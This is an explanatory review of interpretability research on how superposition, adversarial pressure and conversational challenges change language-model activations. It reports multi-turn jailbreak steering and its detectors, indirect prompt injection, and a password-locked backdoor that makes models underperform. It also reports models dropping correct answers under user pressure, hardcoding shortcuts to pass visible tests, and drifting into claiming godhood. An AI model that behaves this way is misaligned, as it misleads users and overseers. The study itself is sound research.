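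Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the superposition in a full-sized classifier directly, so they again tested the reverse direction, whether more robust networks have less superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several versions of ResNet18, a common image classifier, that had been adversarially trained at different strengths. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Shi and colleagues object that possible confounds remain untested. Adversarial training may, for example, make a network discard fine detail, which would leave simpler activations to reconstruct whether or not the features overlapped less.

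A second measurement by Gorton and Lewis bears more directly on interference. At the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated 126 latents on average, and images altered by a strong attack activated 351. An attack that works through many small overlaps should activate extra features. A weaker, single-step attack activated only 128 latents at that stage, although it clearly increased the number in the early stages.

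### When robustness increases the number of features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this on networks from a single layer to ResNet-18, using handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes, the width of the networks and the strength of the training attacks, and estimated the number of effective features with the entropy method behind ψ.

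The direction of the change varied with the number of classes and the width of the network:

| Setting | Change in effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Increase, up to about double |
| Three classes | Often an increase under mild training and a decrease under stronger training |
| Ten classes | Decrease, by up to 60 per cent |
| Narrowest single-layer networks | Decrease at every number of classes |
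| Widest single-layer networks | Increase, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Decrease of up to half in early layers, up to a fourfold increase in deep ones |

Bereska and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the task's difficulty with the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one with little capacity has to drop features and keep a smaller, more robust set. Both trends were statistically strong overall. The researchers list some exceptions as unexplained, such as two-class networks that had fewer effective features than three-class ones.

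The finding rules out the claim that a more robust network always has fewer effective features, and it is a reason not to rank models by density. If one language model has a higher ψ than another, training may have given it extra features that make it harder to push off course, or it may have packed too many features into too little space. Language models face a very broad task, which by this account would favour dropping features, but Bereska and colleagues suggest that very large models might not face capacity limits at all.

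Adding overlap could still make a network more vulnerable when everything else stays the same, even if adversarial training raises density and robustness together. Adversarial training also changes the features, how they are arranged, and how far typical inputs lie from the boundary between two answers. Any of these changes could outweigh the harm from extra overlap. Bereska and colleagues call for experiments that constrain superposition directly and then measure robustness, because their own results are correlations.

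The count of effective features is also an imperfect measure of overlap. A layer with 500 neurons could go from 100 effective features to 200 and still have a separate dimension for each one. The table gives the increases as ratios, so they do not establish that the layers had entered superposition.

This distinction may help reconcile the two studies of ResNet-18. The robust networks that Gorton and Lewis examined were trained to classify images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10. According to Bereska and colleagues, the harder task should favour fewer features. Applying both measures to the same networks would test that explanation.

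### Interference in language models

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for exploitable interference in language models. They used existing sparse autoencoders for two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, to find pairs of latents whose directions overlapped although their written descriptions had little in common. One pair involved places and programming data types. They then activated one latent in a pair and measured whether the model became more likely to produce words associated with the other.

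In one experiment, adding a latent's direction to the model's activations affected another latent's words more when the two latents overlapped more. This held when a regression controlled for similarity in meaning. Another experiment used directions calculated from the gradients of particular tokens. Its effects were about ten times as large, but they are weaker evidence for interference because they did not clearly depend on the measured overlap, and because directions for the target itself worked less well than directions for the interfering features.

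The experiment closest to a conversation changed only the prompt. Gong and colleagues prefixed the prompt with short pieces of text that strongly activated one latent, and counted how often words of the target type rose into the 30 most probable next tokens. They took the text from patterns that the two small models shared and tried it on larger models trained to follow instructions. The results for three types of target were as follows, in per cent.

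| Target | Model | Text for the target itself | Strong overlap | Weak overlap | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8 | 20.8 | 19.6 | 18.2 |
| Places | Gemma-2-9B | 10.2 | 12.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Places | Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.1 | 24.5 |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 31.9 | 32.9 | 30.6 |
| Numbers | Gemma-2-9B | 48.4 | 29.9 | 30.6 | 27.2 |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-70B | 25.6 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
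| Science | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 20.1 | 19.0 | 17.9 |
| Science | Gemma-2-9B | 46.8 | 20.4 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| Science | Llama-3.1-70B | 67.3 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

Text chosen for strong overlap beat text for a random feature in all nine rows, by between 0.3 and 6 percentage points, with a statistically significant difference in eight. It beat text chosen for weak overlap in seven. Gong and colleagues say the pattern did not carry over clearly to several other types of target. The abstract of *Signal in the Noise* on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper for 2026, calls the transfer reliable. That is generous for differences this small, even though most are unlikely to be due to chance.

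Strongly overlapping text succeeded less often than random text for science words in Pythia-70M (23.1 against 28.6 per cent) and for numbers in GPT-2 Small (30.3 against 34.7 per cent). This is a further reason for doubt, because if interference between the identified features caused the effect, the effect should appear at least as consistently in these small models, where the researchers found the interference.

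Some of the effect may also come from ordinary associations between topics. Gong and colleagues had two other language models check 459,229 overlapping pairs for less obvious connections, and at least one of the models found a plausible connection in 27.7 per cent of them. When asked which of two pairs was more closely related, one of the models chose the strongly overlapping pair over a weakly overlapping one 64.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Text about one subject may therefore raise the probability of words about another because the two occur together, in which case the model would be using what it learned rather than misreading one feature as another.

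With these reservations, the experiment shows that text chosen using two small models can slightly shift the next-token probabilities of much larger models without access to their activations. It compares pairs of features within each model, so it does not show whether a denser model would shift further. It also measures only outputs, so it cannot establish that the kind of activation change called strain caused the shift.

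### From a small perturbation to eight messages

A user typing "Are you sure?" has far less control than the attacker in a toy network. The user chooses words, and the model's layers determine which features those words activate. A user who sends the same message eight times isn't searching for overlaps that add up. Steering a model step by step towards a refused request does resemble a search, because each reply shows whether the last message helped. But that user gets only a few attempts, whereas a gradient gives an attacker the best direction for every part of the input at once.

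Repeating a challenge does not necessarily make interference accumulate. In the toy attacks, many small contributions add up within a single activation, but each message in a conversation occupies new positions, and attention combines earlier positions with weights that sum to one. Eight copies of a challenge therefore do not automatically have eight times the effect of one, although together they may receive more attention than the original question.

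A bigger difference is that an adversarial example contains nothing a person would recognise as a reason to change the answer, whereas in a challenge the user plainly disagrees. A model that has learned to defer to users may then change its answer without any interference between features. Interference would play a part if, for example, the direction for "the user disagrees" overlapped with the direction for "the answer is false", so that activating one partly activated the other. But that overlap might also be a useful part of the representation, because the two often occur together in real conversations.

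No study appears to have measured density and resistance to multi-turn pressure in the same language models. Bereska and colleagues measured the density of Pythia-70M but not its robustness, while Li and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-32B abandoned its answers but not its density. Gong and colleagues say that very little empirical work has examined what polysemanticity means for the safety of language models.

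A suitable experiment would train several versions of one chat model on the same data, with the same instructions about how to treat users, and vary only the density. Researchers could do this by narrowing a layer, as Stevinson and colleagues did, or by splitting neurons into sparser ones without increasing the number of nonzero weights. The second method lowered several measures of polysemanticity in work that Shi and colleagues describe. Each version would need several training runs, because chance differences in training can change how features are arranged.

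Narrowing a layer can also make a model worse at its task. In the vision transformers, it reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89 to 59 per cent at the narrowest setting. A less capable language model might abandon more answers simply because it had lower confidence in them. The comparison should therefore use questions that every version answers correctly, with a similar gap across versions between the logits of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer.

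The researchers would then measure each version's density under identical settings and run it through a pressured conversation and a closely matched calm one. The distance between the two sets of activations would measure strain, and the number of correct answers the model abandoned would measure the visible effect. The researchers could also apply small, deliberately harmful changes to each version's activations. If the denser versions were no more vulnerable even to those, there would be little reason to expect density to matter in conversation.

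Suppose the denser versions did prove more vulnerable. A larger shift in their activations under conversational pressure would then support the link from density to strain, whether or not more answers changed. If their activations shifted no further than those of the other versions, in an experiment large enough to detect a modest difference, the analogy with adversarial examples would fail for conversation. If the denser versions changed more answers without a larger shift, density might be affecting the size or direction of the shift needed to change an answer, and measuring only the distance between activations would miss that effect.

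## What strain can mean, and what is measured inside a model under conversational pressure

Strain could reasonably mean four different things, and each needs its own measurement. The simplest measure is the distance between activations.

### Four meanings of strain

Strain could mean more interference from the features that pressure activates. A researcher would calculate Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*v*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)*f*ⱼ, in the earlier notation, for the same feature in both conversations and compare the results. The directions and values would have to come from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder computes the values from the same crowded activation, so its estimates contain some of the error the researcher wants to measure.

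Displacement is how far the activation moves between a calm conversation and a pressured one, whatever the cause. The researcher takes activations from the same layer and an equivalent position in each conversation and calculates the length of their difference, ‖*h*_pressure − *h*_calm‖. An alternative is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two activations, which ignores changes in their length. Neither measure requires a list of features, but both also pick up harmless differences between the conversations.

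Competition is a narrower sense of strain, in which the model represents two answers, or two goals such as accuracy and agreement with the user, and the weaker one gains on the stronger. It is measured as the gap between two probe readings or between two logits. In the most common failure that Li and colleagues found in strong reasoning models, the reasoning kept reaching the right option while the reply gave a wrong one. Competition up to the last step would produce that pattern, but the text alone is not enough to establish that competition occurred.

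Reorganisation occurs when a direction starts to represent something else. A direction that marks true statements in a calm conversation might, under pressure, mark statements that the user wants to hear. To look for this, a researcher fits a probe on calm text and then, after the pressured conversation, applies it to questions with known answers.

An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. Suppose a layer has one direction for the right answer and a perpendicular one for the wrong answer, with values of 1 and 0 in the calm conversation. The user then disagrees.

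| Effect of the disagreement | Displacement | Reading for the right answer | Reading for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activates "the user disagrees" at 3, at right angles to both answers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Activates "the user disagrees" at 3, with an overlap of −0.2 with the right answer | 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Weakens the right answer to 0.6 and strengthens the wrong one to 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

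The displacement is the same with and without interference, and is smallest where the two answers compete most closely. Reorganisation has no row because a single activation cannot show it. If the direction for the right answer came to mark the user's preferred answer, and the user preferred the right one, none of the numbers would change.

### Choosing the calm conversation

The useful quantity is how much further an activation moves than a harmless difference in wording would move it. Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, calculated this excess for models that handle images as well as text. They asked each model which of two captions fitted a picture, and recorded the activation just before it answered. The competing caption was either wrong in one respect, such as an object or a relation, or a rewording of the correct caption. For each picture, they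 measured how far the activation in each case lay from a reference activation for the correct caption, then subtracted the distance for the rewording from the distance for the wrong caption.

They kept only the pictures for which the model rejected the wrong caption in both orders of presentation. The excess was still positive in models from all three families tested. When they used captions from unrelated pictures as the comparison, the result depended on the model, so the extra movement may not be specific to captions that are nearly right. A wrong caption also contains information that a rewording lacks, and a model has to represent that information to process the caption properly. The experiment contains no conversation, but a researcher could adapt its design to one by comparing "Are you sure?" with a neutral request of the same length, such as "Say it again."

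*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examines only outputs, but it uses a closer control for conversations, replaying the same committed answer to the same question with and without the user's challenge. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the challenge acted as a request to recheck the answer, and the resulting changes were mostly towards the truth. If a model's activations moved in such a conversation, part of the movement would come from rechecking the answer. A measure of displacement would count that part as strain even when the rechecking improved the answer.

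### Movement during a stepwise attack

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, followed the activations of four open models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, through conversations in which a user gradually steers towards a harmful request. At each user turn, Kulkarni ran the whole conversation so far through the model and recorded the last token's activation at one layer in the middle or later part of the network. If *v*ₜ is the activation at turn *t*, five numbers describe its movement:

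- the size of the latest step, ‖*v*ₜ − *v*ₜ₋₁‖
- the cosine similarity between *v*ₜ and *v*ₜ₋₁
- the path length, which is the sum of all the steps so far
- the acceleration, which is the latest step minus the previous one
- the average step so far

Path length differs from displacement. An activation that moves five units away and then straight back has a path length of ten and a final displacement of zero. Kulkarni found longer paths in attacks than in harmless conversations, and calls this "adversarial restlessness". Kulkarni's explanation is that an attacker first builds trust, then probes, and then makes the harmful request, and each change of phase moves the activation to a new region.

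Kulkarni tested the idea on 797 synthetic conversations with Gemma 3 27B. A classifier that received only the current turn's activation detected 76.2 per cent of the attacks. With the five numbers added, it detected 93.8 per cent and wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of the harmless conversations. The difference shows how much the history of movement adds to a single activation, but not how activations compare with text. Kulkarni also reports detection of at least 97 per cent in every category of attack, which is hard to reconcile with 93.8 per cent overall if both figures describe the same classifier.

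The results depended heavily on the training data. Classifiers trained only on synthetic conversations flagged 99.1 per cent of harmless conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats. After training on three sources together, they detected 85 to 89 per cent of attacks across the combined test set, with 2 to 4 per cent false alarms, but only 47 to 71 per cent of the attacks in the real chats. When Kulkarni left SafeDialBench, a set of scripted attacks, out of the training data, the classifiers detected none of its attacks. When it was included, they detected almost all of them, but the set contains no harmless conversations, so a classifier could succeed by recognising its style.

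Classifiers also transferred poorly between models. Kulkarni trained them on the five numbers alone for one model and tested them on the others. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 50.4 per cent. Kulkarni considers this close to chance. They scored 62.7 to 73.1 per cent on the model they were trained for. Classifiers trained on Gemma 3 did not transfer at all. Longer paths appeared in all four models, but no common threshold or pattern identified an attack.

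Conversation length remains a possible cause. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the classifier's inputs because it helped the classifier exploit length, and detection improved by 1.2 percentage points. But path length cannot fall as a conversation continues, so it still contains information about the number of turns. A simple threshold on path length caught 99 to 100 per cent of attacks in the combined test set, but it also wrongly flagged 29 to 62 per cent of harmless conversations.

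The harmless synthetic conversations cover security, hacking and similar subjects, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognizing the field. But they do not have to change subject as sharply as an attack does. In one of Kulkarni's examples, the user begins with cloud providers and ends up asking how someone might avoid triggering a monitoring system. A harmless conversation that changed subject as much might produce an equally long path. Kulkarni proposes subtracting the movement in a topic-matched control, but leaves this to future work.

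Wording is also hard to rule out as an explanation. A classifier that used only word frequencies detected 95.1 per cent of attacks, though it also flagged 58.6 per cent of harmless conversations. Kulkarni argues that content matters little to the activation-based classifier, because removing the 1,000 most important of 65,536 autoencoder latents reduced its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. But those 1,000 latents accounted for 93.9 per cent of the importance that the classifier gave to its inputs, so the remaining 64,536 may have contained the same information.

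Another model, Qwen3-235B, wrote both sides of the synthetic conversations, so the measurements show how a model's activations move as it reads an attack, not how they move when it is about to comply.

### Pressure from an evaluator

In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) varied the tone of a single follow-up message. The main experiment used Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small open model, and four coding tasks with impossible constraints, such as finding the largest number in an arbitrary list in constant time without looking through it. After the model's first attempt, the user reported the test results and continued in one of eight ways. The calm message asked for the most truthful general answer. The urgent message said that a system was down and users were suffering. The message labelled "pressure" said that only the visible tests mattered and that a narrow shortcut was acceptable.

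Usman ran 20 conversations for each framing and averaged the activations at the last token of the responses. The table gives each average's distance from the calm average at the final layer. It also gives the number of final replies with shortcut words, such as "hardcod" and "visible tests", and the number of those with honesty words, such as "impossible" and "cannot".

| Framing | Distance from calm | Replies with shortcut words (of 20) | Replies with honesty words (of 20) |
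|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 41.01 | 3 | 3 |
| Approval | 39.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 34.84 | 0 | 6 |
| Threat | 27.77 | 2 | 2 |
| Encouragement | 24.64 | 0 | 4 |
| Shame | 24.27 | 0 | 2 |
| Pressure | 24.13 | 11 | 0 |
| Calm | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The urgent message moved the activations furthest but had a modest effect on the replies, while the message labelled "pressure" moved the activations least and had the largest effect. A friendly question about why the task was impossible moved the activations further than a threat to cancel the project. Usman concludes that the size of a movement does not reliably predict its effect on behaviour, and that its direction may matter more.

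The ranking is uncertain. Elsewhere, Usman reports a distance of 34.24 between "pressure" and calm at the same layer, apparently from a smaller rerun, and that figure would move "pressure" from last place to fourth. The table also doesn't show how much of each figure is noise, because the calm row is zero by definition. The distance between two separate batches of calm conversations would show this.

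The wording of the messages could explain much of the effect on replies. The "pressure" message contains "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", two of the phrases that count as signs of a shortcut, so a model that merely repeated the user's words would be scored as taking one. The calm message contains "cannot" and "general case", which count as signs of honesty. A better sign of cheating is code that passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one. This happened in 3 of 20 runs under "pressure", once under the approval framing, and never under the other six.

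The experiment controls the task and the number of turns but not the instructions, because one message permits a shortcut and another asks for honesty. A difference between the activations may simply represent the difference between these requests.

Usman also tried steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. In the 2B version of Qwen 3.5, adding the direction from calm to "pressure" raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 51.8 to 58.7 per cent. In the 0.8B model, it lowered the probability from 15.8 to 11.8 per cent. With only four test prompts, neither result is strong evidence about whether displacement causes the behaviour.

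### The shape of many activations

Another approach measures the arrangement of thousands of activations at once. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) used persistent homology, a mathematical method for describing the shape of a cloud of points. Each point was the activation of the last token in one prompt. The method connects points that lie within a certain distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance. As the threshold rises, separate points merge into clusters, and loops form and later fill in. The researchers recorded the thresholds at which these changes happened.

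Fay and colleagues compared clean prompts with prompts that contained an indirect injection, an instruction hidden in a document the model has been asked to use. In all six models tested, the clusters in the injected case merged at larger distances, so the points were more spread out. There were usually fewer loops, and those that formed lasted longer. They call this simpler large-scale shape "topological compression". But the number of loops showed no consistent trend in the largest model, Llama 3 70B, and one part of the pattern reversed at the last layer examined in each of two others.

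Compression here means a loss of small-scale variety in the shape of the cloud of activations, not crowding, since the activations lie further apart. The researchers did not measure density, and neither finding establishes how many features share a dimension. An earlier version of the work, *Holes in Latent Space* (Fay, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also reports larger average cosine distances among adversarial activations, which again points to greater spread.

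The researchers also found the pattern in two of the models after fine-tuning them to underperform unless a prompt contained a password. This training, which installs what is known as a backdoor, changes the model's weights, whereas a conversation does not. The injection also leaves the weights unchanged, but it comes in a single input and nobody disputes the model's answer. Both findings therefore bear on conversational pressure only by analogy.

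A classifier using the shape measurements separated clean from injected activations perfectly at every layer. But each item it classified summarised 4,096 activations, so the result doesn't show that a single conversation has a recognisable shape. For Mistral 7B, an ordinary linear method classified individual activations with at least 99.5 per cent accuracy. The two kinds of prompt are evidently easy to tell apart, and an obvious reason is that the injected prompts contain an extra instruction, often about a harmful subject. Fay and colleagues compared clean samples with other clean samples, which rules out sampling noise as the cause of the difference, but not length, topic or wording.

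Fay and colleagues' breakdown by outcome is more informative about behaviour. In the middle layers, activations varied in more directions than on clean prompts when the model carried out or ignored an injected instruction, and in fewer when it refused. They interpret this as the model devoting more of its capacity to instructions it does not refuse. Topic could also explain part of the difference if the refused instructions were mostly the openly harmful ones, which may resemble one another.

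### Directions that flip during a conversation

The most direct evidence of reorganisation comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question followed by "Yes" and, separately, by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. They then fitted a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones. If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, their measure is

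margin = Σ [φ(*q*, true answer) − φ(*q*, false answer)]

A positive margin means that the true answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the false answers do.

In a warm-up experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of each real answer. After this instruction and two examples, the margin on new questions turned negative. A similar probe for ethical answers also flipped. The probe may have been detecting the answer the model ought to give all along, which is the true one unless the user asks for the opposite.

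Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that it had to follow the truth in both. They tested it by replaying two longer conversations, produced by other models or people, as though Gemma had taken part. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe still separated true from false answers to general questions, but its scores flipped on questions about the subject of the conversation. For example, it came to score the claim that the model has subjective experience as more factual than the denial. The flip appeared about a third of the way through the network, where a probe could first read factuality, and continued through the later layers.

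Gemma's answers changed as well, as these accuracy figures show, in per cent.

| Questions about | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not given | not given | 0 |

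An observer who asked the right questions would therefore have noticed the change without access to activations. The researchers used their own view of which answers about consciousness are factual, which some people would dispute. They included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

To check whether replaying someone else's words had caused the flip, the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where its replies required it, and got similar results. They also replayed a role-play in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Stories changed the readings far less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun left them almost unchanged, and one about a conscious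 language model named Gemma had a somewhat larger effect.

Length alone cannot explain the flip, because the general questions came after the same long conversations and kept a positive margin. The story about a conscious model shows that topic alone has a limited effect. The two-sided argument is the best control, because the role changes completely from one turn to the next while the topic and length barely change. It controls less well for wording, since each side of the argument also uses different words.

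Lampinen and colleagues think that the representations reflect the role the model is playing rather than a change in its underlying knowledge. In a further test that fits this view, they ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them. The margin on the chakras questions moved substantially back towards the true answers but stayed below zero. The margin on general questions unexpectedly shrank, though 94.8 per cent of the answers to them were still correct.

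The chakras conversation resembles stepwise steering more than "Are you sure?", and opposite day is an open instruction, so neither has a user repeatedly challenging a correct answer. It is still unknown whether eight bare challenges could flip a direction. The researchers also took their readings after the answer token, so the readings cannot show that the flipped representation produced the answer.

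### A calm probe in a pressured conversation

Suppose a probe for truth gives the model's answer a score of 0.9 in a calm conversation and 0.3 after eight challenges. The model may represent the answer as less likely to be true. But the probe may instead have learned a property that correlates with truth in calm text, such as being the answer an assistant is expected to give. If the two no longer correlate under pressure, the score falls even though the model represents the truth as clearly as before.

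Opposite day shows that this can happen, and surface wording can cause a similar problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in early layers, a direction that classifies affirmative statements correctly can classify negated ones the wrong way round. By the middle layers, a direction that works for both takes over. A model defending its answer against a user probably writes more negations than an unchallenged one, so an early-layer probe might react to the word "not".

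In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe on models' first answers to short factual questions, then applied it unchanged to their answers after follow-up messages. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when a wrong answer became right and fell when a right answer became wrong, as a measure of truth should. But the score also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer after being asked to answer again, which happened for 79 of the 80 distinct questions in one set of persistent errors. Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether an answer persists, not whether it is true.

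A probe that fits its training examples too closely could produce a pattern much like the one Tran found. This can happen because Tran usually worked with 200 questions per set, while an activation has thousands of entries. Such a probe would give wrong first answers unusually low scores and right first answers unusually high ones, so almost any change at the next turn could raise the low scores and lower the high ones. Testing the probe on questions it was not trained on removes this problem. On such questions, the result held for Qwen2.5-7B, had some support in Llama-3-8B after Tran cleaned up that model's answers, and did not hold for four other models.

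Tran's design controls better for topic and wording. The question stays the same, while in the follow-up the user asks again, agrees, challenges the answer without offering an alternative, or supplies a right or wrong answer. Asking again adds a turn without a challenge, which partly controls for length. Answers changed mostly when the user supplied one. If a study compares a calm conversation with one in which the user insists on a particular wrong answer, the activations will therefore probably be affected by the mention of that answer as well as by the disagreement.

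Steering can fail for the same reason as a probe. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that, with no earlier conversation, pushed Gemma towards answering "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same intervention pushed it towards "No" on questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, the intervention still pushed it towards "Yes". A researcher who tested the intervention only without an earlier conversation, or only in the consciousness conversation, would have missed the reversal.

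A second probe could help distinguish reorganisation from a loss of information. The researcher would fit it on answers given under pressure and test it on new questions from other pressured conversations. If it separated true from false answers where the calm probe failed, the information would still be present in a different form. The training questions would have to include cases in which the user is right, or the probe could learn to detect disagreement with the user instead. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will later give in to pushback. Such a probe can be useful even if nobody knows what property it detects.

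Displacement avoids the problem because measuring it requires no probe, but it does not show what the movement means. The problem still affects interference. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the usual interpretation of sparse autoencoders assumes each feature keeps its meaning throughout a text. If a latent's meaning changes during an argument, a sum over overlapping latents no longer measures errors in reading the original feature.

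None of these activation studies measures density or calculates the interference between features under pressure. The closest they come to comparing models by density is comparing them by size. Lampinen and colleagues found that representations flipped most in Gemma 3 27B, somewhat less in the 12B version and hardly at all in the 4B version. Larger models may represent more features, but they also have more dimensions, so their density could be higher or lower. The 4B model may also have been worse at following the long conversations, as the researchers note. Estimating ψ for all three would show whether density rises with size, but three models would be too few to separate the effect of density from that of general ability.

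## How an internal change can fail to reach the output

In Usman's experiment, the message that moved the activations furthest had only a modest effect on the replies. This is less surprising given that a change in a middle layer has to pass through the remaining layers, a normalisation step, a matrix multiplication, the softmax and the choice of a single token before a reader can see it. Any of these steps can weaken or remove the change. How much is lost is easiest to calculate for the last few steps.

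### From the final activation to a token

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe the last steps for a standard model. If *x* is the activation that leaves the last layer, the model first normalises it:

*x̂* = (*x* − mean(*x*)) / √(variance(*x*) + *ε*)

The mean and variance are computed over the vector's own entries, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The normalization then applies learned constants, which researchers usually fold into the next matrix, the unembedding matrix. Row *u*ᵢ of that matrix gives token *i* the logit *z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ·*x̂*.

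Normalisation discards scale. If every entry of *x* doubles, the top and bottom of the fraction both double, so *x̂* and the logits hardly change. Yet the displacement measure from the previous section, ‖*h*_pressure − *h*_calm‖, would equal the full length of the original activation. Adding the same number to every entry also has no effect, because the formula subtracts the mean. Many newer models skip the subtraction and only divide by the typical size of the entries, so they discard only scale.

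The softmax discards something too. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so only differences between logits matter. For two tokens A and B at temperature 1,

*p*_A / *p*_B = exp(*z*_A − *z*_B)

Suppose two answers, labeled A and B, share nearly all the probability. In a calm conversation, A's logit is 4 higher than B's, which gives A a probability of about 0.98. Under pressure, the difference shrinks to 1, and A's probability falls to about 0.73. With greedy decoding (temperature zero), the model writes A both times, so the output doesn't show the change.

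When A's logit is far ahead, even a large change in its lead barely affects its probability. If the lead falls from 10 to 5, for example, the probability falls only from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. Researchers who compare a calm conversation with a pressured one should therefore compare the gaps between logits where they can, rather than relying on probabilities.

Under greedy decoding, a reply stays the same only if the leading token keeps its lead at every position. This depends on the narrowest margin in the reply, which may occur at a word unrelated to the answer, such as a choice between "commonly" and "usually". Once one token changes, the rest of the reply can change too. A change in the activations therefore has more chances to alter a long explanation than a single answer letter, but a changed word need not mean that the model favors its answer any more or less strongly.

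### Directions that barely move the logits

The lead of A over B equals (*u*_A − *u*_B)·*x̂*, so it changes only when *x̂* moves along the direction *u*_A − *u*_B. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions, normalisation fixes the length of *x̂* at about 64, *u*_A − *u*_B has a length of 1, and the lead is 4. A change of length 3 directly against *u*_A − *u*_B cuts the lead to 1, while a change of the same length in a random direction typically alters it by 3/64, or about 0.05. Movement at right angles to *u*_A − *u*_B, however large, does not change the lead provided that the length of *x̂* stays the same, though it will usually affect other tokens.

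A change along a given direction would leave the output probabilities untouched only if the unembedding matrix shifted every token's score by the same amount. GPT-2 Small need not have any such direction, since it has 50,257 tokens and only 768 dimensions. Yet Stolfo and colleagues found that training had left about a dozen directions in this model that barely affect the scores. They broke the matrix down into 768 perpendicular directions, each with a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches anything along it. The values drop close to zero at around the 755th, and the directions from there on form what they call an effective null space. Because these values are not exactly zero, a large enough movement along one of these directions would still change the scores slightly.

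The model uses this space to control its confidence. A layer contains thousands of units called neurons. Each one adds a fixed direction to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. By 2024, researchers knew of some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 that had unusually large weights but very little direct influence on the logits. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights, and should have shrunk any that didn't improve the model's predictions. Stolfo and colleagues showed that these "entropy neurons" write almost entirely into the effective null space. Their output lengthens the activation vector, so normalisation divides everything by a larger number and all the logits move closer together.

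If a neuron adds a component at right angles to *x* and as long as *x* itself, normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector by a factor of √2, which reduces a lead of 4 to 2.8. If the added component is 3.9 times as long as *x*, the lead falls to 1. The order of the tokens stays the same in both cases, so text generated by greedy decoding doesn't change.

The fall from 4 to 1 in the earlier example could thus have two causes, both of which give the same ratio between the two letters. Answer B may have gained on answer A, which would be competition in the sense of the previous section. Or the model may have become less confident overall, in which case the gain is not specific to B, and tokens far down the list have gained too.

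To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, then repeated this with the divisor in the normalisation step frozen at its original value. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a substantial difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small part of the effect. This is good evidence because they intervened on the neurons instead of only correlating their activity with the output. They also found entropy neurons in several other model families, up to LLaMA2 7B. They described a second group of last-layer neurons, which move the predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in ordinary text. The model falls back on this distribution when it is very uncertain.

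When text repeats an earlier sequence, a model tends to continue it as it went the first time. In one case study, entropy neurons lowered the model's confidence in such continuations, which limits the error when the text turns out not to repeat. A conversation with eight copies of "Are you sure?" and eight similar answers is full of repeated text, so some of the movement in its token probabilities may come from how the model handles repetition, regardless of what the user is repeating. A calm comparison conversation would have to be just as repetitive to rule this out.

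All the models in the 2024 study are old, and it is uncertain how closely the newest ones follow the same pattern. But the study still gives reason to be careful when estimating what a direction does by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. This common shortcut would have wrongly suggested that the entropy neurons do almost nothing. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, still use it to list the words that a direction favours, but they rely on interventions for their claims about behaviour.

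### A change that surfaces at a later token

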